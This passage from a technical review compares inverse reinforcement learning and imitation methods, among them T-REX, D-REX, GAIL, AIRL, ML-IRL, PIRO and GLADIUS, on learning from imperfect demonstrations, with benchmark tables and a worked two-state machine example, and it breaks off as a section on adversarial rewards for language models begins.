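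The second step holds for any reward that depends only on the current state and action. The first step is less certain, because few methods match the expert exactly. Ho and Ermon's duality theorem shows that the learner balances closeness to the expert against entropy. With their quadratic penalty at $k=10$, the learner slips 14% of the time and does slightly worse than the expert. With the same setting, the learner does better than a bad expert, slipping 56% of the time when the expert slips 60%. This is because the entropy term pulls every learner's slip rate towards 39%, where entropy is highest.

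Restricting the reward also keeps the learner from matching the expert, sometimes to the learner's advantage. Suppose the designer knows that Stopped is never better than Working and allows only rewards that respect this. For the expert who slips 60% of the time, the most likely allowed reward is the same for both states. The soft-optimal learner then slips 39% of the time and has a return of 0.740, compared with the expert's 0.649. Syed and Schapire's method, which assumes that Working is good, would never slip. But a restriction can also make the learner worse than the expert. If the reward could not distinguish the two states or the two actions, the learner would slip 39% of the time even after watching the expert who slips 10% of the time.

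### Planning again on the learned reward

The argument concerns the trained policy. If training also produces a reward, a planner can maximise it without the entropy bonus. AIRL's state-only reward for the machine is 2.336 higher in Working than in Stopped, so a greedy planner never slips and gets a return of 1. Just halving the temperature reduces the slip rate from 10% to 1.5%. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey's helicopter controller outperformed its flawed demonstrations in this way.

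GAIL's final discriminator gives the planner nothing to work with, because it rewards every policy on the machine equally.

Greedy planning helps only if the inferred reward ranks the states correctly. The table shows what happens as the expert gets worse. The third column is the reward in Working minus the reward in Stopped, and the returns are calculated with the true reward.

| Expert's slip rate | Return of expert and matched learner | Inferred reward gap | Return after greedy planning |
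|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.917 | 2.336 | 1 |
| 30% | 0.787 | 0.585 | 1 |
| 45% | 0.712 | −0.375 | 0.526 |
| 60% | 0.649 | −1.367 | 0.526 |

For the expert who slips 60% of the time, the inferred reward is 1.367 higher for Stopped. A planner that maximises this reward slips at every opportunity, so it does worse than both the expert and a policy that copies the expert's mistakes.

The 45% row is more surprising, because this expert makes the right choice more than half the time. Under the soft-optimal model, however, an indifferent agent slips only 39% of the time, so an expert who slips more often than that appears to want to be in Stopped.

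A simpler remedy, which needs no reward, is to always take the matched policy's most probable action. This works equally well for GAIL and behaviour cloning. On the machine, it gives a return of 1 for every slip rate below 50%, including 45%. Whether it is better than planning depends on why the expert slips. If the 45% expert were soft-optimal, it would prefer Stopped, and the planner would be right to slip.

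If economists are right that the choices depend on influences hidden from the observer, the slips may not be mistakes. For example, the operator may have stopped the machine whenever it sounded wrong. A learner that never slips would then miss these good decisions, and one that slips at random 10% of the time would do no better, because it would stop the machine at the wrong moments.

### Learning from ranked trajectories

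In 2019, two related methods tried to get past the demonstrator by using information about which demonstrations were better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, argued that IRL ties the learner to the demonstrator because it looks for a reward that justifies the demonstrations. Their method, T-REX, looks for a reward that explains a ranking of them. If $R_\theta(\tau)$ is the total learned reward along trajectory $\tau$, and $\tau_i\prec\tau_j$ means that $\tau_j$ ranks higher, T-REX minimises

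$$-\sum_{\tau_i\prec\tau_j}\log\frac{\exp R_\theta(\tau_j)}{\exp R_\theta(\tau_i)+\exp R_\theta(\tau_j)}.$$

This is the loss of a classifier that predicts which of two trajectories is better. Training the classifier requires no interaction with the environment. A reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, but it is inconsistent with any strict preference.

In the machine example, a ranking can correct a systematic error. Suppose one operator slips 60% of the time and another 80%, and someone ranks the first operator's run higher. In 100 steps, the first operator's machine spends about 38 in Stopped and the second's about 44. A state-only reward can fit this ranking only if it makes Stopped worse than Working. A planner using that reward never slips, even though both operators usually did, because the reward is learned from the difference between their runs.

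To test T-REX on simulated robots, Brown and colleagues trained an agent on the true reward, saved its policy at regular intervals, and recorded a 1,000-step trajectory from each saved policy. They kept only the worst 9 to 40 trajectories, depending on the test, and ranked them by true return. They trained five reward networks on 5,000 random pairs of 50-step excerpts, then trained a new policy on the networks' average reward. Across these tasks and a set of Atari games, the new policies often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration.

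The comparison with standard imitation learning is somewhat unfair, because the ranking came from the true reward, which the other methods had no access to. On the robots, the new policy's reward also included the benchmark's own penalty for large joint torques. Brown and colleagues checked that this penalty alone does not make a robot walk. They also found that T-REX tolerates considerable noise in the ranking, and that it can learn from a beginner who improves over time by ranking later attempts as better. *TROFI* (2025) reduces the labelling further by applying the ranking loss to a fixed dataset in which only some trajectories have a rank.

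D-REX, the method in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), produces the ranking without human help:

1. Clone the demonstrator's policy.
2. Run the clone several times, replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones.
3. Rank the runs by how little noise they contain.
4. Fit a reward to the ranking with T-REX and train a policy on it.

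D-REX assumes that added noise makes behaviour worse. This holds for the expert who slips 10% of the time, because replacing half of the clone's choices with coin flips raises the slip rate to 30%, and D-REX learns that Stopped is bad. It also holds for the expert who slips 45% of the time, for whom maximum-entropy IRL infers the wrong preference. But for the expert who slips 60% of the time, the same noise lowers the slip rate to 55%, so D-REX ranks the better runs lower and learns that Stopped is good. On simulated robots and Atari games, D-REX did better than standard imitation methods and could significantly surpass the demonstrator, so its assumption held for the demonstrators in those tests.

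### Weighting demonstrations by confidence

Another approach keeps the matching objective but changes what the learner matches. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) treats the data as a mixture of optimal and non-optimal behaviour. Some of the demonstrations come with a confidence score, which is the probability that they are optimal. One of the paper's two methods, 2IWIL, predicts the missing scores, then gives high-scoring data more weight in adversarial training. The other, IC-GAIL, uses the scores within the matching objective itself.

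Weights on whole trajectories can raise the learner only to the level of the best demonstrator. If all the weight goes to the operator who slips 10% of the time, the learner slips 10% of the time. Weights on single state-action pairs can make the learner better than that, but they have to account for the consequences of a mistake. Giving weight zero only to the slips leaves the steps in Stopped in the data, and a learner that starts in Working can reach Stopped only by slipping. Those steps therefore need weight zero too, although the operator did nothing wrong in them.

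When no scores are available, an algorithm can try to learn them. The method in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) trains a policy on weighted demonstrations using an inner loss, then evaluates the policy with an outer loss and adjusts the weights accordingly. It still needs outside information, because the outer loss has to measure how good the policy's behaviour is.

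Without such information, the learner tends to copy whichever demonstrations are in the majority. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) warns that estimated confidence is likely to drift towards the suboptimal demonstrations when these dominate the data. *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (2021) found the same limit on two classic control tasks, getting a car up a hill and swinging up a two-link pendulum. When one deliberately misleading demonstration was added to a set of good ones, the paper's method gave it zero weight and stayed accurate, while the other methods became less accurate. Once the misleading demonstrations outnumbered the good ones, every method behaved almost at random.

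### Demonstrators who fail in different ways

Two papers from 2026 study data in which good behaviour is the minority. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) built datasets from two policies for each simulated robot, a fully trained one and an early, much weaker one. Six artificial demonstrators each supplied 5,000 state-action pairs, and the share of good pairs varied from 10% to 90%. The table gives average returns. ILEED is a maximum-likelihood form of behaviour cloning that estimates each demonstrator's skill, and LEOS-IL is the paper's own method.

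| Task | Average of the data | Behaviour cloning | ILEED | GAIL, all data | LEOS-IL | GAIL, good data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,016 | 1,342 | 1,428 | 1,387 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,989 | 2,318 | 1,526 | 3,036 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| Swimmer | 191 | 21 | 17 | 77 | 305 | 294 |
| Walker | 3,097 | 308 | 440 | 949 | 3,959 | 3,703 |

If GAIL matched the data exactly, it would earn the data's average return, but it earned less than half of that on every task. An average of two occupancy measures is also a valid occupancy measure, so a policy with the average return exists. GAIL failed to find it, perhaps because its policy network could not represent two different gaits in the same state. Mixed data can thus lower the learner's return far more than one would expect from the demonstrators' own errors.

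LEOS-IL learns from the differences between demonstrators. It trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each state-action pair. A formula can convert these predictions into the probability that the pair came from the good policy, but it requires each demonstrator's skill level, meaning their share of good pairs. These levels are unknown, so the algorithm starts with random guesses and alternates between improving the classifier and re-estimating the levels. It restarts if the estimates are nearly equal. The resulting score then serves as a reward for reinforcement learning, with further corrections as the learner produces its own data.

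The classifier can separate the two kinds of behaviour but cannot identify which kind is the mistake. Pan and colleagues therefore ask a human expert to check five state-action pairs, and they reverse all the scores if most are wrong. Checking one pair worked about as well as checking five. The results are impressive, but the data follow the method's assumptions closely, since every pair comes from one of two policies. In a harder test where only about 10% of the pairs were good, LEOS-IL still scored 5,932 on Ant, but on the other three tasks it scored lower than GAIL trained on the good data alone.

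Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid modelling the errors altogether. For each demonstrator $k$, someone declares an upper bound $\epsilon_k$ on how much return that demonstrator loses. A reward is acceptable only if, for every demonstrator,

$$\max_{\rho}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a)-\sum_{s,a}\rho_k(s,a)\,r(s,a)\le\epsilon_k,$$

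where $\rho$ ranges over all valid occupancy measures and $\rho_k$ is the demonstrator's. These constraints are equivalent to linear ones, and each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of acceptable rewards. From this set, the method picks the reward that most widely separates the demonstrators' average return from that of a policy known to be bad.

One candidate reward for the machine gives 1 for each step in Working, and another gives 1 for each step in Stopped. The operator who slips 60% of the time loses 0.351 under the first and 0.123 under the second. Both losses are within that operator's declared bound of 0.36, so neither reward is ruled out. The operator who slips 10% of the time has a declared bound of 0.1, and loses 0.083 under the first reward but 0.391 under the second. Adding this operator therefore rules out the reward for Stopped. Since the bounds are upper limits, a demonstrator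 can never rule out a reward under which its own behaviour would be optimal.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that act as shortcuts. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best possible return under the learned reward. In the harder version, each demonstrator knew one portal and walked past the others. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043 with the new method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum-entropy IRL. At each portal, 19 of the 20 demonstrators made the same mistake, so fitting the pooled data meant treating that mistake as the expert's preference. In the easier version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, and the shortfall dropped from 0.428 to 0.002 with the new method and from 0.594 to 0.330 with maximum-entropy IRL.

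Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with a small language model that learned to score sequences of calls to arithmetic tools. There were up to five demonstrators, each able to use only one tool correctly. The maximum-entropy model preferred the correct sequence to a nearly correct one in 32% of comparisons, and the new method did so in 70%. A constant reward would score 50%. Part of the new method's advantage comes from the declared bounds and the bad policy, which the maximum-entropy model doesn't use. They acknowledge that such bounds may not be available in practice and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them.

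### Whether likelihood methods escape the noise

Maximum-likelihood IRL has a reputation for coping with noise, because a single slip does not rule out the true reward. Brown and colleagues grant that maximum-entropy methods are robust to limited and occasional suboptimality, but adversarial methods built on the same model share this robustness. With enough data and an unrestricted reward, the most likely policy is the expert's own, including its slips. With a state-only reward on the machine, maximum likelihood and AIRL at its saddle point infer the same gap, 2.336 for the expert who slips 10% of the time and −1.367 for the one who slips 60%. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) lists lower sensitivity to suboptimal demonstrations among AIRL's advantages. That can be true of a new policy planned with AIRL's reward, but not of the policy that matches the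 expert.

Both methods handle slips well when the expert makes worse slips less often, because the soft-optimal model assumes this. Many real slips do not follow this pattern. Suppose the operator hits each of two wrong buttons 5% of the time, and one stops the machine for a minute and the other for a day. Under the model, the equal error rates imply that the operator considers the two outcomes equally bad. A greedy planner would still avoid both buttons, but would make poor decisions if it had to choose between them.

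*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) tested noise of this kind, unrelated to cost, by replacing a share of the demonstrator's actions in the Atari game BeamRider with random ones. Its method, ILDE, scored 11,453 without noise and 10,735 when half the actions were random, and it beat the expert at every noise level. But ILDE also rewards exploration, which tends to earn points in such games, so the result does not show that the imitation reward filtered out the noise.

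A likelihood method can do better if its model includes a separate term for the noise. For example, the model could assume that the expert makes the best choice except for some fixed share of choices, which it makes by coin flip. An expert who preferred slipping would then slip at least half the time, so a slip rate of 45% correctly implies a preference for continuing. Under the soft-optimal model, the same data implied the opposite. But the added term has to fit the expert's errors. For the expert who slips 60% of the time, the coin-flip model also wrongly implies a preference for slipping.

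Beliaev and Pedarsani's method, IRLEED, has two such terms for each demonstrator. One is a bias added to the shared reward, which describes what that demonstrator wrongly values. The other is a precision, the inverse of the temperature, which describes how consistently the demonstrator acts. IRLEED fits the shared reward and all these terms together by maximum likelihood, so more precise demonstrators have more influence on the shared reward.

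The likelihood alone cannot separate the shared reward from the biases, because a shared reward of zero with a different bias for each demonstrator fits just as well. IRLEED therefore penalises large biases, which in effect assumes that the demonstrators' errors roughly cancel. On the machine with all precisions fixed at 1, one operator who slips 10% of the time and one who slips 60% give a shared reward gap of about 0.48 in favour of Working, the average of their individual gaps of 2.336 and −1.367. Adding a second operator who slips 60% of the time lowers the average to −0.13, so the shared reward favours Stopped.

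On a small grid world, IRLEED's policy outperformed maximum-entropy IRL's by an average of 30.3% over 121 combinations of bias and precision. In a simulated lunar landing, Beliaev and Pedarsani generated three imprecise and biased demonstrators, whose average return was 46% of the best one's. With practice in the simulator, IRLEED reached 128% of the best demonstrator's return, compared with 68% for IQ-Learn, the method it builds on. These demonstrators followed much the same error model that IRLEED assumes. The Atari tests are more realistic because they combined a trained agent's play with recordings of skilled people. On the game Qbert, adding the human data raised IRLEED's score from 8,049 to 9,336, while IQ-Learn's barely changed. Beliaev and Pedarsani do not guarantee that IRLEED recovers a better reward, and they examined the recovered rewards only in the grid world.

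Corrupted records need a different kind of term, one that models recording errors. Suppose the operator slips 10% of the time and a logging fault swaps 5% of the actions recorded in Working. The recorded slip rate is then 14%. A likelihood method that treats the log as accurate reproduces that rate and infers a gap of 1.87 instead of 2.34. A method that matches only states does better here, because the state log is intact and implies a slip rate of 10%. GAIL, which matches both states and actions, ends up near 12%, since no policy can match the log exactly. A likelihood method that models the 5% fault rate can recover the correct slip rate and gap, but if it assumed a fault rate of 10%, it would infer a slip rate of 5% and a gap of 3.22.

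More data will not correct for noise in the observations. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (2026) explains that this noise changes the distribution of the recorded state-action pairs, so a standard method that looks for the cost function under which the records come closest to optimal will infer the wrong costs, however long the recording. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (2017) describes a learner that must slip past a patroller whose route it can infer only from sound. The paper's method models the observations explicitly, and its advantage over a method that commits to the single most likely route grew with the noise. When the observation model is unknown, RIMEO, the method in *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Learned Observation Model* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2023), estimates it from the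 data before inferring the reward.

The same repair partly works for AIRL. In the master's thesis *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Noisy Observations*, Shrestha (2025) found that noise in the demonstrations made AIRL perform worse. Shrestha recast reward inference as a likelihood problem that allows for noisy input, and solved it by combining AIRL with two existing techniques for learning hidden representations in sequential tasks. In four standard simulated environments, this method overcame the noise when learning the reward, but was less effective at reproducing the expert's behaviour.

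## Adversarial and likelihood methods compared in experiments

In published tests on simulated robots, likelihood methods usually score higher than adversarial ones when given only one demonstration. But the developers of likelihood methods ran most of these tests, and the same baseline can score very differently between papers. Most of the tests measure the trained policy's performance, and only a few check the learned reward.

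### ML-IRL on simulated robots

Zeng and colleagues tested ML-IRL on five simulated walking and running tasks, using one expert trajectory per task. To keep the comparison fair, they used soft actor-critic as the reinforcement learning algorithm throughout. The table gives average true returns over six runs. The two ML-IRL columns differ in whether the reward depends on the state alone or also on the action.

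| Task | Behaviour cloning | GAIL | IQ-Learn | f-IRL | ML-IRL, state-only | ML-IRL, state-action | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 20 | 2,816 | 2,981 | 3,075 | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| HalfCheetah | −2 | 3,302 | 4,176 | 4,376 | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | −14 | 1,113 | 3,961 | 4,464 | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 760 | 1,154 | 4,363 | 4,572 | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
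| Humanoid | 78 | 3,016 | 5,227 | 5,244 | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

One version of ML-IRL has the best average on every task, but f-IRL beats the weaker version on three of the five. Someone without the true reward would have to pick a version in advance. ML-IRL's leads over f-IRL are also small. On Hopper the lead is 47 points, but the reported margins of error are above 200.

ML-IRL's lead over GAIL is much larger, though it often shrinks with more demonstrations. GAIL's score on Ant rose from 1,154 with one demonstration to 4,234 with ten, while the score of ML-IRL's state-action version stayed near 5,000. GAIL improved similarly on Walker but hardly at all on Humanoid.

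These runs took one million environment steps on Hopper and two million on the other tasks, far fewer than the 25 million that Ho and Ermon used on most of their harder tasks. GAIL reached 2,816 on Hopper within the same million steps, so most of the reduction seems to come from the newer reinforcement learning algorithm rather than from likelihood training.

ML-IRL was not always more stable in these runs, either. With one demonstration on Ant, its state-only version had a margin of error of 26, compared with 422 for GAIL, but with ten demonstrations on Walker, its state-action version had a margin of 733, compared with 62 for GAIL.

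Zeng and colleagues ran the baselines using public code. They could not reproduce IQ-Learn's published results on Ant and Humanoid, so they copied those two scores from the IQ-Learn paper.

### AIRL's poor results

AIRL is missing from the table because Zeng and colleagues found that it performed poorly even after much tuning. Ni and colleagues found the same when they rebuilt AIRL on soft actor-critic. In Fu and colleagues' original tests, however, AIRL came close to the expert's performance on most tasks.

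The later tests changed several things at once. Fu and colleagues used 50 demonstrations and TRPO, while the later groups used soft actor-critic and as few as one demonstration. Ni and colleagues also restricted the baselines' discriminators to states. Nobody has tested these changes separately, so it is unclear which hurt AIRL. Adversarial training in general is probably not the cause, because Orsini and colleagues got good results from AIRL's reward formula with 11 demonstrations. The results do show that AIRL is hard to get working.

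### Reusing the reward on a different body

Zeng and colleagues also repeated Fu and colleagues' disabled-ant test in two ways. In "reward transfer", each method learned a reward from the healthy ant, which was then used to train a new policy for the disabled ant. In "data transfer", the learner had the disabled body from the start but learned from the healthy ant's demonstration.

| Method | Reward transfer | Data transfer |
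|---|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | −1.0 | −11.8 |
| AIRL | 130.3 | −5.4 |
| f-IRL | 156.5 | 188.9 |
| ML-IRL, state-only | 187.7 | 221.5 |
| Training on the true reward | 320.2 | 320.2 |

Reward transfer is the more useful test here because the score depends directly on the learned reward. Training on ML-IRL's reward achieved 59% of the score from training on the true reward. AIRL's score of 130.3 exactly matches the one Fu and colleagues published, so it probably comes from their paper, where the learner used a different reinforcement learning algorithm.

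The comparison between ML-IRL and f-IRL is more informative than the one with AIRL. Both methods learn a state-only reward in a separate network, and both transferred fairly well. Zeng and colleagues attribute IQ-Learn's failure to its $Q$ function, which is tied to the original body's dynamics. The test therefore supports learning a separate state-only reward at least as much as it supports maximum likelihood.

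### Limiting each change to the reward: TRRO and PIRO

In ML-IRL, a reward update that is too large can lower the likelihood. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, propose a framework called TRRO to prevent this. TRRO approximates the likelihood by holding the policy fixed while the reward changes. The approximation matches the likelihood's value and gradient at the current reward. They prove that the true likelihood is at least this approximation minus $C\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest change in the reward of any state-action pair and $C$ is a constant. Each round maximises this lower bound and then finds the soft-optimal policy for the new reward, so the likelihood never decreases.

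The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because $C$ is so large. Suppose the two-state machine's reward starts at zero everywhere and we allow penalties of up to 2.34 for each step in Stopped. The learner spends 1.79 more discounted steps in Stopped than the expert, so each unit of penalty raises the approximate likelihood by 1.79. But each unit also lowers the bound by $C$, which is about 221,000, so the best choice is to leave the reward at zero.

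The reward never changes in any problem, because a change of size $\epsilon$ can raise the approximation by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is always less than $C\epsilon$. The likelihood therefore never falls. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search can get stuck at the old reward, but treat this as a general limitation of such methods.

Chen and colleagues' practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces $C$ with an adjustable weight. It increases the weight when the reward has changed by more than a target amount and decreases it when the reward has changed by less. Otherwise, PIRO resembles ML-IRL. It has no guarantee of its own, but it works much better than the version that uses the theoretical constant. On CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a cart, PIRO reached a return of 314, compared with 19 for that version.

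One experiment compared PIRO with 12 baselines on nine simulated tasks, averaging five runs. Each task had one demonstration, except for a robot hand turning a pen, which had ten. PIRO had the highest return on eight tasks. On Ant it scored 5,967, against 5,383 for ML-IRL and 991 for AIRL. The exception was Hopper, where GAIL scored 3,536 and PIRO scored 3,362. PIRO's largest relative gains were on the hardest tasks. In the smallest of three mazes it scored 25.7, compared with 11.9 for the best baseline and 35.6 for the expert.

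PIRO's learning curves were also steadier than most baselines', although they fluctuated in the mazes. On HalfCheetah, Kostrikov and colleagues' discriminator-actor-critic (DAC) improved in fewer environment steps than PIRO but levelled off at a lower score. An iteration of PIRO took 96 to 178 seconds, about as long as an iteration of ML-IRL, while one of GAIL took 3 to 14 seconds. These figures are only a rough guide to total training time, because the amount of learning per iteration differs between methods.

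There is less evidence about PIRO's reward. In a small grid world, the learned reward closely resembled the true one. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, policies trained on the learned reward usually still landed after Chen and colleagues added wind. Neither test included a baseline, so they don't show that PIRO's reward is better than another method's.

One test used a group of zoo meerkats as demonstrators. Each method learned from 20 annotated videos to predict a meerkat's behaviour and its moves between zones of the enclosure. PIRO matched the movement frequencies best, but AIRL and IQ-Learn also had low errors, so AIRL does not fail in every test.

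### The same baselines with different scores

Chen and colleagues say they used the same walking and running demonstrations as Ni and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues. The baselines' scores should therefore be similar, but many are not. The table compares the two sets of results, using the better version of ML-IRL from Zeng and colleagues.

| Method | Ant: Zeng | Ant: Chen | Walker: Zeng | Walker: Chen | Humanoid: Zeng | Humanoid: Chen |
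|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 760 | 1,632 | −14 | 384 | 78 | 418 |
| GAIL | 1,154 | 997 | 1,113 | 4,158 | 3,016 | 508 |
| f-IRL | 4,572 | 980 | 4,464 | 244 | 5,244 | 470 |
| ML-IRL | 4,984 | 5,383 | 4,505 | 4,795 | 5,390 | 5,573 |

f-IRL nearly matches ML-IRL in one paper and fails completely in the other. Chen and colleagues kept each method's original settings but standardised the batch sizes and the length of training, which may have hurt f-IRL. GAIL's score on Walker nearly quadruples between the papers, while its score on Humanoid falls by five-sixths. A gap between two methods in a single paper is weak evidence when the choice of implementation alone can produce differences this large.

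The most reliable result in these comparisons is that ML-IRL performs close to the expert's level when trained on one demonstration. Two groups found this independently, and the second was promoting a rival method.

### Off-policy gains over behaviour cloning

Cloning scored close to zero on several tasks in these tests, but this may be due to how it was implemented. The clearest evidence comes from a dispute over ValueDICE, an adversarial method that minimises the reverse KL divergence between occupancy measures. ValueDICE is off-policy, so it can learn from data that its current policy did not produce and can train on the demonstrations alone. *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019) introduced ValueDICE and reported that it beat cloning with one demonstration and no practice in the environment.

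Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) reproduced this result in *Rethinking ValueDice* and looked for its cause. Cloning did well early in training but got worse later, a sign of overfitting. With weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, cloning nearly matched the expert, as ValueDICE did. ValueDICE has its own regulariser and performed poorly without it.

The apparent advantage of occupancy matching came from both architecture and regularisation. Regularisation alone does not explain it, because the original comparison applied ValueDICE's policy regulariser to cloning too. The networks also differed, as the original cloned policy used shared layers to learn both which action to take and how much to randomise it. Li and colleagues found that this sharing hurt cloning considerably, so they trained a policy that outputs a single action.

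Theory also suggests that ValueDICE should have no advantage in this setting. Without practice in the environment, its objective, like cloning's, covers only the states in the demonstrations. Li and colleagues prove that, for a related form of matching in small problems, the cloned policy is the only optimum when there is one demonstration. ValueDICE also beat the original cloning baseline even with the discount set to zero, which makes it ignore the consequences of its actions.

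Practice in the simulator is essential when the demonstrations have gaps, but it isn't always enough. Li and colleagues kept only one step in 20 from ten trajectories and let both ValueDICE and DAC practise. DAC still worked, but ValueDICE failed. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable optimisation, since ValueDICE lacks a standard stabilising technique that DAC uses.

The benchmark tasks favour cloning from complete demonstrations because their outcomes are almost deterministic and every run starts in nearly the same state. A learner that accurately copies one complete trajectory therefore has little chance to drift from it. Zeng and colleagues attribute cloning's score of 20 on Hopper to the lack of data, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that a better implementation would have scored far higher. A fair test of IRL's advantage over cloning needs tasks with random outcomes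 and varied starting states.

### Learning without a simulator

Offline ML-IRL also learns without interacting with the environment, but it needs extra data to train its world model. Zeng and colleagues gave each method 5,000 expert demonstrations, which probably means recorded steps rather than whole trajectories. The extra data came from a partly trained policy ("medium"), from the experience that policy gathered during training ("replay"), or from a mixture of medium and expert behaviour ("mixed"). CLARE, another offline IRL method, used the same extra data, while behavioural cloning and ValueDICE used only the demonstrations.

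| Task | Offline ML-IRL, medium | Offline ML-IRL, replay | Offline ML-IRL, mixed | Behaviour cloning | ValueDICE | CLARE, range | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 7,641 | 9,237 | 11,231 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 437–841 | 12,175 |
| Walker | 3,989 | 3,995 | 4,201 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 237–960 | 5,384 |
| Hopper | 2,453 | 3,046 | 3,347 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 2,888–3,350 | 3,512 |

Offline ML-IRL scored highest in all six comparisons on HalfCheetah and Walker, but in none of the three on Hopper. With the medium data on Hopper, it came last of the four methods and scored 20% below ValueDICE, although Zeng and colleagues describe its shortfalls as small. It did best with the mixed data, as their theory predicts, because those data best cover the states that the expert visits.

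The lead over cloning and ValueDICE partly reflects the extra data, but the lead over CLARE does not. Zeng and colleagues attribute the latter to CLARE matching the behaviour in all the data, which leads it to imitate the weaker policies when they supply most of it. IQ-Learn was too unstable to include.

They also tested a reward learned from the mixed data by using it to label the replay data and training a new policy on those labels. The policy did about as well as one learned by running offline ML-IRL directly on the replay data. Because the robot and its dynamics were the same, this shows that the reward works on new data, but not whether it would work in a changed environment.

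### Measuring the error in the reward

Kang and colleagues directly measured the error in the inferred reward, using a simulated version of Rust's bus-engine problem. In each period, a manager either pays a maintenance cost equal to the bus's mileage, on a scale from 1 to 20, or pays 5 for a new engine, which resets the mileage to 1. They averaged the percentage error over the choices in held-out test data.

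| Method | Error with 50 buses | Error with 1,000 buses |
|---|---|---|
| GLADIUS | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| Rust's method | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| ML-IRL | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Behaviour cloning | 81% | 72% |
| IQ-Learn | 114% | 113% |

Rust's method and ML-IRL used the true transition probabilities and the fact that costs rise linearly with mileage. GLADIUS used a small neural network and did as well without either piece of information. Behavioral cloning and IQ-Learn did badly because their objectives don't identify the true reward. IQ-Learn's error was still 119% with data from 5,000 buses.

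GLADIUS also had an advantage, because it requires the reward of one action, the anchor, as an input. Its estimates for replacing an engine were almost exact, which suggests that replacement was the anchor. Replacements made up 44% of the test choices in Kang and colleagues' breakdown for 50 buses. For the other choices, where the manager paid for maintenance, GLADIUS's error works out at 6.2% and Rust's at 3.5%. With 1,000 buses, GLADIUS had the lower error on maintenance too, at about 0.5% against Rust's 1.2%.

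The score also gives little weight to rare states. With 50 buses, the test data included no decision to maintain a bus at mileage 10, where the true reward is −10. GLADIUS estimated −13.7 and Rust's method −9.7. If engines became more expensive, managers would run their buses longer, and such states would matter much more.

GLADIUS's main advantage is that it scales to states with many variables. Kang and colleagues added up to 100 irrelevant variables to the state, which makes it infeasible to estimate the transition probabilities that Rust's method and offline ML-IRL need. GLADIUS's error rose only to 11%, compared with 289% for behavioral cloning and 321% for IQ-Learn.

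Kang and colleagues expected cloning to beat GLADIUS at imitation on three simple control tasks, because cloning does not have to satisfy a Bellman equation. They report that it consistently did, but their scores support this less clearly. On LunarLander, GLADIUS reached 107% of the expert's return from one demonstration and cloning reached 103%, and cloning led only with seven or more demonstrations. On CartPole, every method tested matched the expert exactly. On Acrobot, where the task is to swing up a two-link pendulum, cloning was slightly ahead. The differences were usually smaller than the variation between episodes, so these tasks are too easy to separate the methods.

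### What each method needs and returns

In the table, "simulator" means any environment where the learner can practise. The rewards listed for AIRL and f-IRL also depend on the identification conditions given earlier.

| Method | Objective | Data needed | Adversarial? | Reward recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Likelihood of the expert's actions | Expert state-action pairs | No | None |
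| GAIL | Jensen-Shannon divergence between occupancy measures | Expert state-action pairs, simulator | Yes | None that remains useful after training |
| ValueDICE | Reverse KL divergence between occupancy measures | Expert transitions; simulator optional | Yes | None |
| AIRL | Classifying transitions, with the policy's probability filled in | Expert transitions, simulator | Yes | State-only reward, up to a constant and a scale |
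| f-IRL | A chosen divergence between state frequencies | Expert states, simulator | Partly: a discriminator guides the reward updates | State-only reward, up to a constant and a scale |
| ML-IRL | Likelihood of the expert's actions | Expert trajectories, simulator | No | One of many shaped rewards, unless restricted to states |
| PIRO | Likelihood, with a penalty on changes to the reward | Expert trajectories, simulator | No | As for ML-IRL |
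| Offline ML-IRL | Approximate likelihood in a learned world model | Expert trajectories, other recorded transitions | No | As for ML-IRL, but errors in the world model distort it |
| IQ-Learn | Likelihood, with a penalty on large rewards | Expert transitions; simulator optional | No | A small reward that fits the behaviour |
| GLADIUS | Likelihood plus the Bellman error at anchor actions | Expert transitions, anchor rewards | No | Full reward, if the anchor rewards are correct |

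## Adversarial rewards for language models

Developers usually improve a language model after its initial training by fine-tuning it on example answers or by reinforcement learning. The reward for reinforcement learning may come from people's preferences between answers or from a verifier, which is a program that checks whether an answer is right. Many tasks, such as writing a poem or a grant proposal, have plenty of good examples but no verifier, and collecting preferences is slow and expensive. Adversarial methods are meant to obtain a reward from the examples alone. They have improved models' answers in several experiments, but there is less evidence that their rewards stay useful after training.

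### Text as a decision process

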